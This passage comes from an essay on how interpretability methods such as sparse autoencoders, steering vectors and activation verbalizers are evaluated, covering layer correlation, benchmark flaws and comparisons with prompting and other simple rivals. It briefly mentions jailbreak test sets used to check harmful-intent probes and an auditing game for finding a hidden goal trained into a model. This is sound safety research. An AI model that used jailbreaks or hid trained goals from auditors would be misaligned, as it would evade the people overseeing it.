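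Trott also points out that nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would look like. Researchers test the models they can download, many of which have similar designs and training text, so even results from five model families may not be fully independent.

### How much 26 layers are worth

Suppose a new method beats its rival at all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. The layers come from the same training run, and each one only adds to the running total it receives, so neighbouring layers have similar activations. Let ρ be the correlation, across models, between the gains at any two layers. As evidence about models in general, n layers are then worth

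$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent results. If ρ is 0.8, 26 layers are worth 26/21, or about 1.2. Twenty layers are also worth about 1.2, and no number of layers can be worth more than 1/0.8 = 1.25. If ρ is only 0.3, the 26 layers are worth about three. The true value is usually unknown, because estimating it takes results from several layers in each of several models.

Error bars computed from the layers of one model can be badly wrong. The usual standard error depends on how much the gains differ from layer to layer, which leaves out how much they differ from model to model. It is too small by a factor of

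$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{1-\rho}} = \sqrt{\frac{21}{0.2}} \approx 10$$

for 26 layers with a correlation of 0.8. A gain of 0.02 with a reported standard error of 0.004 would look very convincing, but the correct standard error for a claim about other models would be about 0.04.

This isn't a problem if the claim is only about Gemma-2-2B, because outperforming existing methods at all 26 of its layers is good evidence that the method is better throughout that model.

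### A gap that changed between layers

Two layers of the same model can also give different results. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with frozen null controls at two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. The table shows sparse probing accuracy with one latent for a trained JumpReLU SAE and the best of its five controls.

| Model and layer | Trained SAE | Best control | Control trails by |
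|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 0.704 | 0.702 | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | 0.813 | 0.736 | 9.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | 0.798 | 0.768 | 3.9% |

Testing only layer 12 might suggest that full training doesn't improve this metric, while testing only layer 19 would suggest a clear benefit. The gap grew by 0.075, but chance may explain part of that growth, since with three seeds per score its 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.01 to 0.16. For BatchTopK SAEs the gap grew less, from 4.0% to 6.0%.

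Testing another layer can also show that a metric has stopped working. At layer 12, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.72 on RAVEL and the frozen decoder scored 0.55. At layer 19, the trained SAEs and all their controls scored between 0.49 and 0.51, close to the 0.5 that an edit that does nothing would score. The best control trailed by only 0.5% there, but this is little evidence that the control is as good as a trained SAE, since RAVEL hardly separated any of them.

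Llama-3-8B has the same problem. One of its controls apparently failed to train, since its explained variance was zero and its probing accuracy was exactly 0.5. That control still scored 0.485 on RAVEL, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Of the three settings, only layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B gives a useful RAVEL comparison.

### A lead that disappeared in a smaller model

In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs had a clear lead on spurious correlation removal (SCR) in Gemma-2-2B, but not in Pythia-160M, which has less than a tenth as many parameters. Reconstruction results were consistent across the two models, but results differed on the metrics that use labelled concepts (SCR, TPP, sparse probing and absorption).

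Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model. These metrics assume that a model represents spelling, professions and demographic groups well, and Pythia-160M probably does so less well. Weaker representations would also make SCR scores noisier, because SCR divides the improvement in accuracy by the largest improvement possible. An error of 0.01 in the measured accuracy changes the score by 0.03 if that maximum is 0.30, but by 0.10 if it is 0.10.

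A simple check would be to report how accurately an ordinary probe detects each concept in both models. If the probe does well in Pythia-160M, this explanation becomes much weaker. Before comparing the methods, authors should also decide how accurate a probe must be for a model to count. Otherwise, they could explain away any model on which their method loses.

Chanin's later audit suggests another explanation for the disagreement between the two models, which is that SCR can undervalue even a perfect SAE. Matryoshka's lead in Gemma-2-2B may therefore not have meant that its latents were better. If so, the disagreement is a reason to distrust SCR, and testing more models with it would not settle which SAE design is best.

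### Three steering methods on up to 36 models

Researchers have often tested their new steering methods on only a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging in size from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

One of the methods, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual. It compares the final layer's predictions with an earlier layer's and favours tokens that have become more likely in between. Its inventors had tested it only on the first generation of Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues ran it on ten models, trying several settings for each and keeping the best result.

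On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, DoLa improved accuracy in two of the ten models, left it unchanged in five and lowered it in three. On FACTOR, which asks models to choose the correct continuation of a news text, it helped in three, made no difference in four and hurt in three. Only Llama 7B, which belongs to the model family used in the original paper, improved on both tests.

Even Llama 7B gained less from DoLa than the original results suggested. The original evaluation added up scores that were not proper probabilities, which can favour answers of a certain length. On one TruthfulQA measure, it reported a rise from 0.41 to 0.64. When Da Silva and colleagues corrected the calculation, the score rose only to 0.52. They also found that correct and incorrect answers tend to become likely at the same layer, so a comparison with an earlier layer can't tell them apart. This probably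 explains why DoLa does so little in other models.

The other two methods are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. If a prompt lists several words with their opposites, for example, a model can give the opposite of the next word. A task vector is the activation at one layer for such a prompt, which the researcher copies into the model as it processes a prompt without examples. A function vector is a sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, which the researcher adds to the model's activations. Da Silva and colleagues tested both methods on 11 tasks and compared their accuracy with that of ordinary five-example prompts. The table shows the share of model and task combinations that reached 50% or 90% of that accuracy.

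| Method | At least half | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% |

The "best settings" figures are biased upward, because Da Silva and colleagues searched over layers, strengths and numbers of heads, then kept the highest score on only 50 test words per task. But the jump from 20% to 52% shows that a broad test with fixed settings can make a method look worse than it is. Settings that suit one model may be wrong for another, so tuning has to be part of the test on each model.

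A broad test can also support a narrower claim. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven tested models with at least 13 billion parameters, so someone who only uses large models might still find them useful.

### Easy and hard datasets

More datasets help most when they are difficult for different reasons. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, show this with models that process DNA. They first used a language model to extract information from 3,575 genomics papers published between 2010 and 2025. A manual check of 100 papers confirmed 98% of the extracted information. In 86% of the papers, researchers used only one interpretability method. Nearly half relied on visual inspection to judge the explanations, and most reported only one to three successful examples.

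Zhou and colleagues then tested five attribution methods on three models that predict whether a transcription factor, a protein that helps control genes, binds to a stretch of DNA. A public database lists many of the binding sites, so they could check whether each attribution map marked the right place. Of the five proteins they chose, CTCF and MAX were meant to be easy because they bind to long, clear patterns. GATA1 binds to a very short pattern. SP1 and TBP bind in regions with an unusual mix of DNA letters, so a model might predict binding from the mix without finding the site.

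The methods often gave conflicting results. When Zhou and colleagues ranked the positions in each sequence by importance, the two methods that agreed most had an average rank correlation of only 0.37, and one pair's was slightly negative. In one of the three models, the typical overlap between the marked region and the real site was over half for CTCF, only 20 to 40% for GATA1 and MAX, and close to zero for SP1 and TBP with every method.

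A paper that tested only CTCF could truthfully report that all five methods find binding sites. Successful examples would be easy to find even for SP1. The dataset has 1,808 SP1 sequences with known sites, so a method that marked the right place in only 2% of them would still produce about 36 good pictures to choose from.

A map that misses the binding site could still describe the model accurately. If a model predicts SP1 binding from the overall share of Gs and Cs, an accurate map should spread importance over the whole sequence. Zhou and colleagues also masked the highest-ranked letters, and for SP1 and TBP the prediction hardly changed, whichever method ranked the letters. We would expect this if the methods had failed, but also if the model used the whole sequence.

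Steering results vary between datasets too. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) compared steering methods on eight datasets and four models and found that a method's success often came from only some of the datasets. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier findings that steering can work on average but have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some prompts.

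The ranking of methods can also change with the language of the prompts. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much 13 methods increased the presence of a concept in a model's answers, on a scale from 0 to 2. FLAS came fifth with English prompts, with an increase of 1.06, but twelfth with Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts, with an increase of 0.47. A-PSR came first both times.

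### Choosing the layer

Authors who can test only one layer have to pick it somehow, and their choice can decide the result. Suppose two steering methods have these scores:

| Layer | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 13 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

Comparing two methods at the same layer favours whichever method suits that layer. The new method leads by 0.05 at layer 20, its best layer, but trails by 0.03 at layer 13, the old method's best. When each method uses its own best layer, the new one leads by 0.01.

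Yang and colleagues explain that they used layer 20 for every method that edits a single layer because the inventors of three of those methods had used it. This choice may favour those three. Layer 20 is also about three quarters of the way through Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, but slightly less than halfway through Gemma-2-9B, which has 42. Any difference between their results for the two models could therefore come from model size or the layer's relative depth.

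For steering and probing, it is usually fairest to select layers for each method from the same list, using validation data. The number of layers listed counts towards the tuning budget, and the final scores must come from separate test data.

An SAE is meant to describe the activations at a particular layer, so comparing one SAE design at layer 8 with another at layer 20 would make little sense. Authors should choose a few depths in advance, such as a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model, and train both designs at each.

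Reporting the average score over layers alongside the best layer's score is also useful, as Da Silva and colleagues did. Task vectors scored high at their best layers but low on average, so users have to search for the right layer in each new model. A method that works almost as well at most layers would be easier to use, even if its best score were slightly lower.

### Averages, wins and worst cases

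DoLa's results on ten models show how much the choice of summary matters when a paper covers many models. Changes are in percentage points.

| Summary | TruthfulQA | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Mean change | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Models better, same, worse | 2, 5, 3 | 3, 4, 3 |
| Largest gain | +6 (Llama 7B) | +5 (Llama 7B) |
| Largest loss | −5 (Qwen 2 72B) | −3 (Pythia 6.9B) |

DoLa clearly helped one model and hurt others, even though its mean effects are close to zero. Without Llama 7B, the means fall to −0.8 and −0.3. Authors should report results on the models they used to develop a method separately from results on new models, since they may have kept adjusting the method until it worked on the original ones.

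The mean result across models is most useful to someone choosing a default method for many models. Someone with one model needs to know how much the results vary and how bad they can get. But the worst result tends to get worse as authors test more models, even if the method stays the same, so a method with a worst loss of 5 points over ten models may be no less reliable than one with a worst loss of 2 points over three.

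Win rates are easy to understand, and the sign test shows whether chance could explain them. If two methods are equally good and ties are impossible, each has a 50% chance of winning on any model. The chance that either of them wins on all n models is

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

If a new method wins in five out of five models, the p-value is 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Six out of six gives 0.03. If the method loses once, it needs eight wins in nine models (p = 0.04), because seven in eight gives 0.07. The models have to be independent, so six layers of one model don't count as six wins, and two sizes from the same family probably count as less than two.

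The sign test ignores the size of each gain, so six wins by 0.001 count as much as six wins by 0.1. Authors should therefore also report the gain on every model. Ten numbers fit in a small table, and readers can use them to compute whichever summary they need.

### How much breadth to ask for

Researchers with little compute can get more information by testing fewer layers of more models. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours on an A100 GPU to train each SAE. At that rate, training a new design and one rival at all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B would take 624 GPU-hours, while training both at one middle layer of four similarly sized models would take 96 GPU-hours. If the models' results were independent, the second approach would provide four independent results, compared with the 1.2 from all 26 layers in the earlier example.

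For a new SAE design from a small group, a reviewer could reasonably ask for a full comparison on one model and a check of the main result on a model from another family, at two depths in each. The second model can reveal that a gain depends on the first, though two models aren't enough to show that a method is better in general. The second model should be one on which the metric works, and RAVEL's scores near 0.5 show that this isn't guaranteed.

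Researchers have less reason to test a method narrowly when it needs little or no training. Trott analysed nine runs of four models, each at 16 points in training, on a laptop. Zhou and colleagues sort their advice by effort. The easiest steps, none of which requires training another model, are to apply at least three attribution methods, compare them with random importance scores and report results for all test cases instead of selected ones.

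Evidence from one model is enough to show that something is possible, or to disprove a claim that a method always works. It is also enough when only that model matters, for example when a company wants to know which probe best detects harmful requests to its own product.

Chanin's advice against SCR and TPP extends beyond Gemma-2-2B, the only model in which he saw their scores fall during training. He acknowledges that other model families may behave differently. His tests on artificial data don't depend on any language model.

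Authors can keep a claim about one model honest by naming the model wherever they state the claim. To complete the NeurIPS checklist, Korznikov and colleagues had to say whether the claims in their abstract match how far the results can be expected to apply in other settings. Papers often state such limits only deep in the text. The abstract of SAEBench reports that Matryoshka SAEs "substantially outperform other architectures on feature disentanglement metrics" without naming a model, and Karvonen and colleagues mention the exception in Pythia-160M only in the body. Adding "in Gemma-2-2B" to the abstract would have avoided the problem.

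## Practical tasks and rivals that do not use the method

A method can beat its rivals in many models, on a sound metric and with equal tuning, and still have no practical use. Most of the comparisons so far used proxy metrics such as explained variance, which matter only if they predict something people want. The result of a practical task matters in itself. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who got a negative result with SAE probes, looked for tasks they could describe without mentioning interpretability, such as detecting harmful requests.

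A win on a practical task is stronger evidence than a win on a proxy because doing the task better is useful in itself, as when a detector catches more harmful requests. If a method produces latents that are easy to describe, someone still has to show that those latents are useful for something, and interpretability scores only weakly predict how well latents work for steering.

Practical tasks also allow comparisons with more kinds of methods. Only SAEs and similar methods have an L0, so papers that report it compare SAEs with other SAEs. But any method that might make a model talk about baseball can be tested on that task, including simply asking the model to do it. A method that edits activations could beat every other method of its kind and still do worse than asking. Comparisons with methods that don't use the model's internals also help readers interpret a good score. If counting words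 detects a concept as well as reading activations does, the score doesn't show that the activation method reveals anything about the model.

A single practical task gives only limited evidence about a method. Smith and colleagues warn that a success may not carry over to less carefully chosen cases, and that a failure may only mean the task didn't suit the method.

### Steering against prompting

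*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning. It used instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts at each of two layers in each model. The concepts came from public descriptions of SAE latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it.

For each concept, the steered model answered ten ordinary instructions. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for concept, instruction and fluency, and the answer's score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, a rule that Wang and colleagues later used. Each method's steering strength was chosen from 14 options using five of the instructions, and its final score came from the other five. A separate test measured how well each method detected the concept in texts. The table shows averages over the four combinations of model and layer.

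| Method | What it received for each concept | Steering, 0 to 2 | Detection, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The concept's description | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | 72 texts containing the concept | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 144 labelled texts | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 144 labelled texts | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | The latent with that description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE-A | 144 labelled texts, used to choose a latent | 0.157 | 0.917 |
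| Word counts | 144 labelled texts | Not applicable | 0.914 |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, learns one direction for both detecting and steering. For prompting, the researchers had a language model turn the description into an instruction, which they placed before the user's request.

Prompting ranked first and needed no labelled texts. Its lead was largest on Gemma-2-9B, where it scored about 1.07 at both layers, compared with 0.19 and 0.14 for the SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, the best fine-tuning method did about as well as prompting.

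The supervised methods had an advantage over the plain SAE because they could learn from labelled texts. SAE-A removes some of this advantage by using the same texts to find the latent that best detects the concept. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering, so the latent that best detects a concept often can't steer the model to produce it.

The detection results are weak evidence about the value of reading activations, because a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, almost the same as SAE-A and within 0.03 of the best method. Wu and colleagues explain that word counts exploit statistical quirks in text written by language models, and a language model wrote the examples that contained the concepts. Since word counts already do this well, a better method has little room to score higher on this test.

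Taking the concepts from latent descriptions does not necessarily favour SAEs, because the descriptions are based on the texts that activate a latent and can be shallow or wrong. Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions partly explain the SAEs' low scores. Their results show that picking a latent by its public description steers the model far worse than simply asking it, but the dictionary may still contain latents that would steer well.

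### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that the benchmark used the wrong latents. Some latents mainly respond to the input, others mainly influence the output, and few do both. For example, one latent is active on the word "primary". When they amplified it, the model started to write "school school school", as if continuing from "primary". Another latent promotes the word "hair", and amplifying it by the right amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

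To find latents of the second kind, they first list the 20 tokens that a latent's direction promotes most when passed straight to the model's final prediction step. They then amplify the latent while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and look at whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has |V| tokens, they compute

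$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\mathrm{out}} = P_{\mathrm{amplified}} - P_{\mathrm{normal}}$$

For a token ranked near the top of a large vocabulary, the factor in brackets is almost 1, so the output score is roughly the increase in the token's probability. Computing the score takes one run of the model and no labelled texts. Latents with low output scores were then dropped, and the AxBench steering test was repeated on Gemma-2-9B.

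| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, published by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, published by Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, published by Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The abstract reports a two- to threefold improvement from the first row to the third. But the scores had already risen by the second row, before any filtering. Compared with that row, the filter improved the score 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31, where three quarters of the total gain came from repeating the test.

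Arad and colleagues suggest that the repeat scored higher because they had drawn different instructions, or because scores from a judge model are unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If these changes nearly tripled the SAE's score at layer 31, they may have raised the other methods' scores too, but the scores for ReFT-r1 and prompting are copied from the original paper. We therefore can't tell whether filtered SAEs really beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31. At layer 20, they reached 87% of its published score. (The paper gives 90.7% of the best comparable method, but that figure matches LoRA's score of 0.602.)

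The filter also limits the SAE's average to the concepts whose latents passed, while the published averages for the other methods cover all 500. If, for example, the filter kept 40% of the concepts and the user had no way to steer towards the rest, the SAE would score 0.4 × 0.546, or about 0.22, over all 500. A fairer comparison would score every method on the concepts that passed and report how many did.

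Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, tested the filter under the original AxBench rules, on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. They compared the areas under curves of steering score against the share of concepts kept, which accounts for missing concepts. Their own filter, in which a language model judges each latent from descriptions of both its inputs and its effects, did 23.2% better than no filter and 30.5% better than the output score. The output score therefore did about 6% worse than no filter.

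They were promoting a rival filter, but they applied both filters to the same generated texts with the same judge, and they don't claim to have refuted the result on the larger model. They also found that the rule for choosing the steering strength mattered more than either filter. On the same texts, Arad's rule averaged 0.105 and the AxBench rule averaged 0.140, partly because the AxBench rule selects directly for the judge's score. Even a 23% gain on 0.140 would bring the SAE to only about 0.17, while prompting scored 0.731 at that layer.

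The evidence for the distinction between a latent's inputs and its effects is stronger than the evidence for the filter based on it. Liu and colleagues examined 215 latents for which they had good descriptions of both, and the two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of them. For example, one latent is active on text about tourism but promotes place names such as Malibu and Kauai, so someone who chose it to make a model discuss tourism would get a list of destinations.

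### Choosing latents with labelled data

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) brought SAEs close to the LoRA score. They collected posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag posts with labels such as "baseball". For every latent and every tag with at least 50 posts, they measured how well the latent's activity predicted the tag, using a version of F1 that adjusts for how common the tag is. They removed latents with low output scores and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs from each forum. They then steered Gemma-2-9B with each remaining latent, treating its tag as the concept.

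On several forums, the average steering score was about the same as LoRA's published score. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their procedure on seven forums and one layer, and it also worked on the four other forums and a second layer. Removing the output score from the procedure made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement came from matching latents to tags. They acknowledge that prompting still did better than steering, although their paper's full title includes the claim that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". They also had little success steering Llama-3.1-8B with public SAEs.

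The comparison with LoRA has the same weakness as Arad's, because LoRA's score comes from the original AxBench concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen did run prompting on their new concepts, and its score also rose, possibly because "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than many latent descriptions. LoRA might have improved for the same reason. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a separate steering strength for each latent. They present this as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues also describe choosing a strength for each concept.

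Choosing latents with labelled data changes what the results show. AxBench starts with a concept and measures how well each method can produce it. Jørgensen and Hansen start with the whole dictionary and keep the latents that best match some tag. Their results therefore show that a dictionary contains good steering latents for some concepts, but not whether it contains one for the particular concept a user has in mind.

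The SAE also no longer has the advantage of needing no labels, because each tag came with at least 50 posts. Someone with 50 labelled posts about baseball could also compute a difference in means or train LoRA. A fair test would give these methods the same posts and tags. If the SAE still did as well as LoRA, that would be a success for SAEs, and using one would take little extra work for people who already have the dictionary.

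Jørgensen and Hansen also question the judge. When they steered a model towards Spain, it wrote a code example in Spanish, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. Mistakes like this may lower the scores for steering more than those for prompting, since prompted answers usually name the concept. But a small trial with Danish students found no clear evidence that the judge favoured one method. A larger trial with human raters would be worth running before anyone draws conclusions from small differences between the methods' scores.

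They also consider prompting a somewhat unfair rival, because developers train models to follow instructions. This explains why prompting wins, but the comparison should still include it, since most users can write a prompt. The case for steering would be stronger on tasks where prompts fail, for example because users have found ways around them. A paper that makes this argument should test steering on such a task.

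### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues chose a task on which they expected SAEs to have an advantage. They thought a probe on a few meaningful latents would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data than a probe on all the activations. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B to detect requests with harmful intent, then tested them on different datasets with new jailbreaks (text added to a request to get round a model's refusals). They also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

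They had 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 in the shifted test set. The ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the shifted set. Probes on a single latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted it and did nearly perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but they were clearly worse on the shifted set, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

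The SAEs might have lacked suitable latents because their training data contained no real conversations, so the team trained them further on chat data. This closed only about half the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations instead of the activations themselves. On the shifted set, this probe scored 0.048 lower than the ordinary probe when the reconstructions came from the original SAE, and 0.039 lower when they came from the retrained one. The reconstructions had therefore lost some of the information the probe needed.

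An SAE probe could at best have tied with a rival that scored 0.999, so the task could show that an SAE was worse but not that it was better. The team would have been satisfied with a close result, though. The task also covered only one concept in one model. SAEs helped the linear probe somewhat, because the team had used them to discover that only the harmless training examples contained questions. The team corrected such flaws before training the final probes, and the linear probe might have generalised less well otherwise. But the team could perhaps have found the flaws without SAEs, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with similar ones.

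Smith and colleagues also came to doubt that even a perfect SAE would win. As in Kantamneni's study, the model may have no simple feature for the concept, and a perfect dictionary would also have latents for misleading patterns. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, made a similar objection in the comments on their post. He thought the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on few concepts, which isn't really a claim about SAEs. He would prefer a test in which a person reads the latents and removes those unrelated to harm, since this would make use of people's ability to understand them.

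A team member replied that detecting harmful intent is a job people care about, so losing at it counts against SAEs whatever the reason. That seems right for someone choosing a detector, but the result is much weaker evidence about whether SAEs describe the model correctly. The team later gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority because of several negative results from different groups, including this one.

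### Deleting the gendered words

SHIFT, which Marks and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), had been one of the best-known practical successes for SAEs. It starts with the biased classifier of professors and nurses that the SCR metric also uses. The user finds the latents that affect the classifier most, checks what they respond to, and deletes the ones related to gender. This makes the classifier fairer even though the user has no examples of female professors or male nurses.

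*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* compares SHIFT with deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and training a new classifier on the remaining text. The table shows accuracy on balanced data for the small model Pythia-70M. The last column gives the lowest accuracy for any combination of gender and profession.

| Method | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
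| Biased classifier | 63% | Not given |
| SHIFT, all 55 chosen latents deleted | 88.5% | 76% |
| SHIFT, only the 10 latents closest to the input | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| SHIFT, only the other 45 latents | 84% | 58.5% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93% | Not given |
| Gendered words deleted, classifier at layer 4 | 86.5% | Not given |
| Gendered words deleted, classifier at layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

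Deleting gendered words matched SHIFT's best accuracy without using an SAE. The ten latents closest to the input, where the model has done little more than look up each token, also did better than the other 45 together. The same post describes a different model whose token vectors, with no further processing, were enough to train a classifier with 92.7% accuracy once the gendered words were deleted. So the task hardly requires a language model or an explanation of how one works.

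The match is less exact than it looks because it depends on the layer. SHIFT used a classifier at layer 4, where deleting words reached only 86.5%. Deleting words works clearly better at layer 1, but the user would need balanced data to find this out, and the task assumes they have none. Biased validation data would probably not help, since a classifier that relies on gender does well on it. Even so, 86.5% is close to what SHIFT achieves without further training, and deleting words takes far less effort than training SAEs and reading 55 latents.

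According to the post, the problem was the task, not SHIFT. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought and is now less confident that SHIFT will work on harder ones. He still thinks the approach is promising, because few other methods can remove an unwanted concept when nobody has labelled data that isolate it. Deleting words is possible only when the concept corresponds to a short list of words, and nobody could write such a list for the difference between telling users the truth and telling them what they already believe.

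The result also weakens the case for SCR, which uses the same biographies. An SAE could score well just by having latents for "she" and "her".

Marks draws two lessons from simple rivals that perform well: the original experiment was less impressive than it seemed, and tasks that need interpretability are rarer than researchers had thought. How much weight each lesson deserves depends on the rival. If the rival also reads activations, as a probe does when researchers study what it responds to, much of the credit shifts to another interpretability method. A rival that only edits text somewhat weakens the case for interpretability as a whole.

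### Describing activations without seeing them

Other methods translate activations into words. A second language model, the verbalizer, receives activations from the model under study and answers questions about them. Patchscopes inserts an activation into the verbalizer while it reads a suitable prompt, and LIT trains the verbalizer to answer such questions.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested both on questions from earlier papers, such as which currency a country has. The verbalizer was a copy of the model under study. Its rival was an ordinary copy that received the original text and the question but no activations. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of question.

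| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On average, reading the text worked as well as or better than reading the activations, even though Patchscopes had an easier test because its answer counted as correct if any of its many attempts contained the right word. Results varied by task. On Llama, LIT was significantly better at naming an athlete's sport (0.84 against 0.76) and significantly worse at naming a food's country of origin (0.45 against 0.58).

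Li and colleagues tested whether a verbalizer could answer by recovering the input text from the activations. They trained a model to reconstruct the input from Llama's activations and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. That copy averaged 0.64, the same as LIT. They also tested a verbalizer with knowledge that the model under study lacked, and its answers tended to come from its own knowledge. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence about the model under study, because it could come from the input text or from the verbalizer's own knowledge. Verbalizers may still read other information from the activations, but these questions can't be used to tell whether they do.

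Later work uses questions that can't be answered from the text. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains verbalizers on questions about the text but tests them on information that doesn't appear in it. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) still consider text recovery a problem that makes these methods hard to evaluate. They released a set of tests for these methods and describe the capability gains from their improved training as marginal.

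*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the clearest reply. It studies verbalizers trained to write descriptions with enough information to rebuild the activations. It applies one verbalizer to three versions of the same model, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word without saying it. All three versions read the same text, but the verbalizer gives a different answer for each. A verbalizer that only recovered the text would give the same answer each time, so this one must be using other information in the activations.

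Secret-word tests also need a null control. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) counts how often a description names the secret word of a different model. This was rare for most words, but with Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with other secrets. A high success rate on the model that hides "book" would therefore be much weaker evidence than the same rate for a word that rarely appears by mistake. The test also counts a description as a success if any of four samples contains the word. If the samples are independent, a verbalizer that produces "book" in 12% of samples regardless of the secret will reach 40%, because 1 − 0.88⁴ is about 0.40.

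These controls rule out text recovery and common words, but they don't test whether a person or another language model could guess the word by chatting with the model, which has learned to hint at the word and will do so in conversation too. If guessing works as well as the verbalizer, the verbalizer isn't yet needed for the task, even though it does read the activations. A harder test would use a secret that the model never hints at.

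### The case for methods that lose

Supporters of SAEs often reply that these comparisons begin with a known concept. Someone who already knows that harmful intent matters can collect examples and train a probe. An SAE might reveal a problem that nobody thought to look for, as when Smith's team noticed that only their harmless examples contained questions. The team isn't sure it would have noticed this with linear probes alone, without reading through the data.

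Methods for discovering unexpected patterns should be compared with strong rivals, just as detection methods should. Keyword searches, clustering of similar texts, and a language model that reads samples and suggests differences can all reveal such patterns without an SAE. Marks mentions an auditing game, in which researchers try to find a hidden goal that others have trained into a model. SAEs had seemed useful for this, but semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, turned out to be a good rival. One of Smith's co-authors now thinks of SAEs as similar to clustering, possibly useful for generating ideas but not yet shown to be better at it than methods that don't need large resources up front.

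Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding unexpected problems. He thinks more of it lies in cases like the one SHIFT addresses, where people know what they want to remove but can't collect examples that isolate it. One of the post's authors doubted that such cases will come up often, since people could put the effort they would spend on interpretability into creating the examples instead. Researchers could test this by giving two teams equal budgets, one to use an SAE and the other to write or generate examples, then scoring both on balanced data neither has seen.

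The claim that a method saves time is more modest, and the usual scores can be misleading about it. An average interpretability score counts every latent equally, but an analyst mostly sees the ones that are active most often. Suppose a dictionary has 9,900 clear latents, each active on 0.1% of tokens, and 100 unclear ones, each active on 20%. By the usual average, 99% of the latents are clear. But on a typical token about 10 clear latents and 20 unclear ones are active, so about two thirds of the latents the analyst sees are unclear. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting an average weighted by how often each latent is active.

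Descriptions that save an analyst's time also take resources to produce. The method by Liu and colleagues uses about 760,000 language model tokens to describe one latent, so a dictionary of 16,384 latents would need about 12 billion. The method may be worth using on a dictionary that many people use, or on only the few latents that someone cares about.

### Testing whether people do better

The best evidence that a method helps people is how well they do with it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Researchers had often explained parts of image classifiers with synthetic images optimised to activate one part as strongly as possible. The simple rival was photographs that strongly activate the same part.

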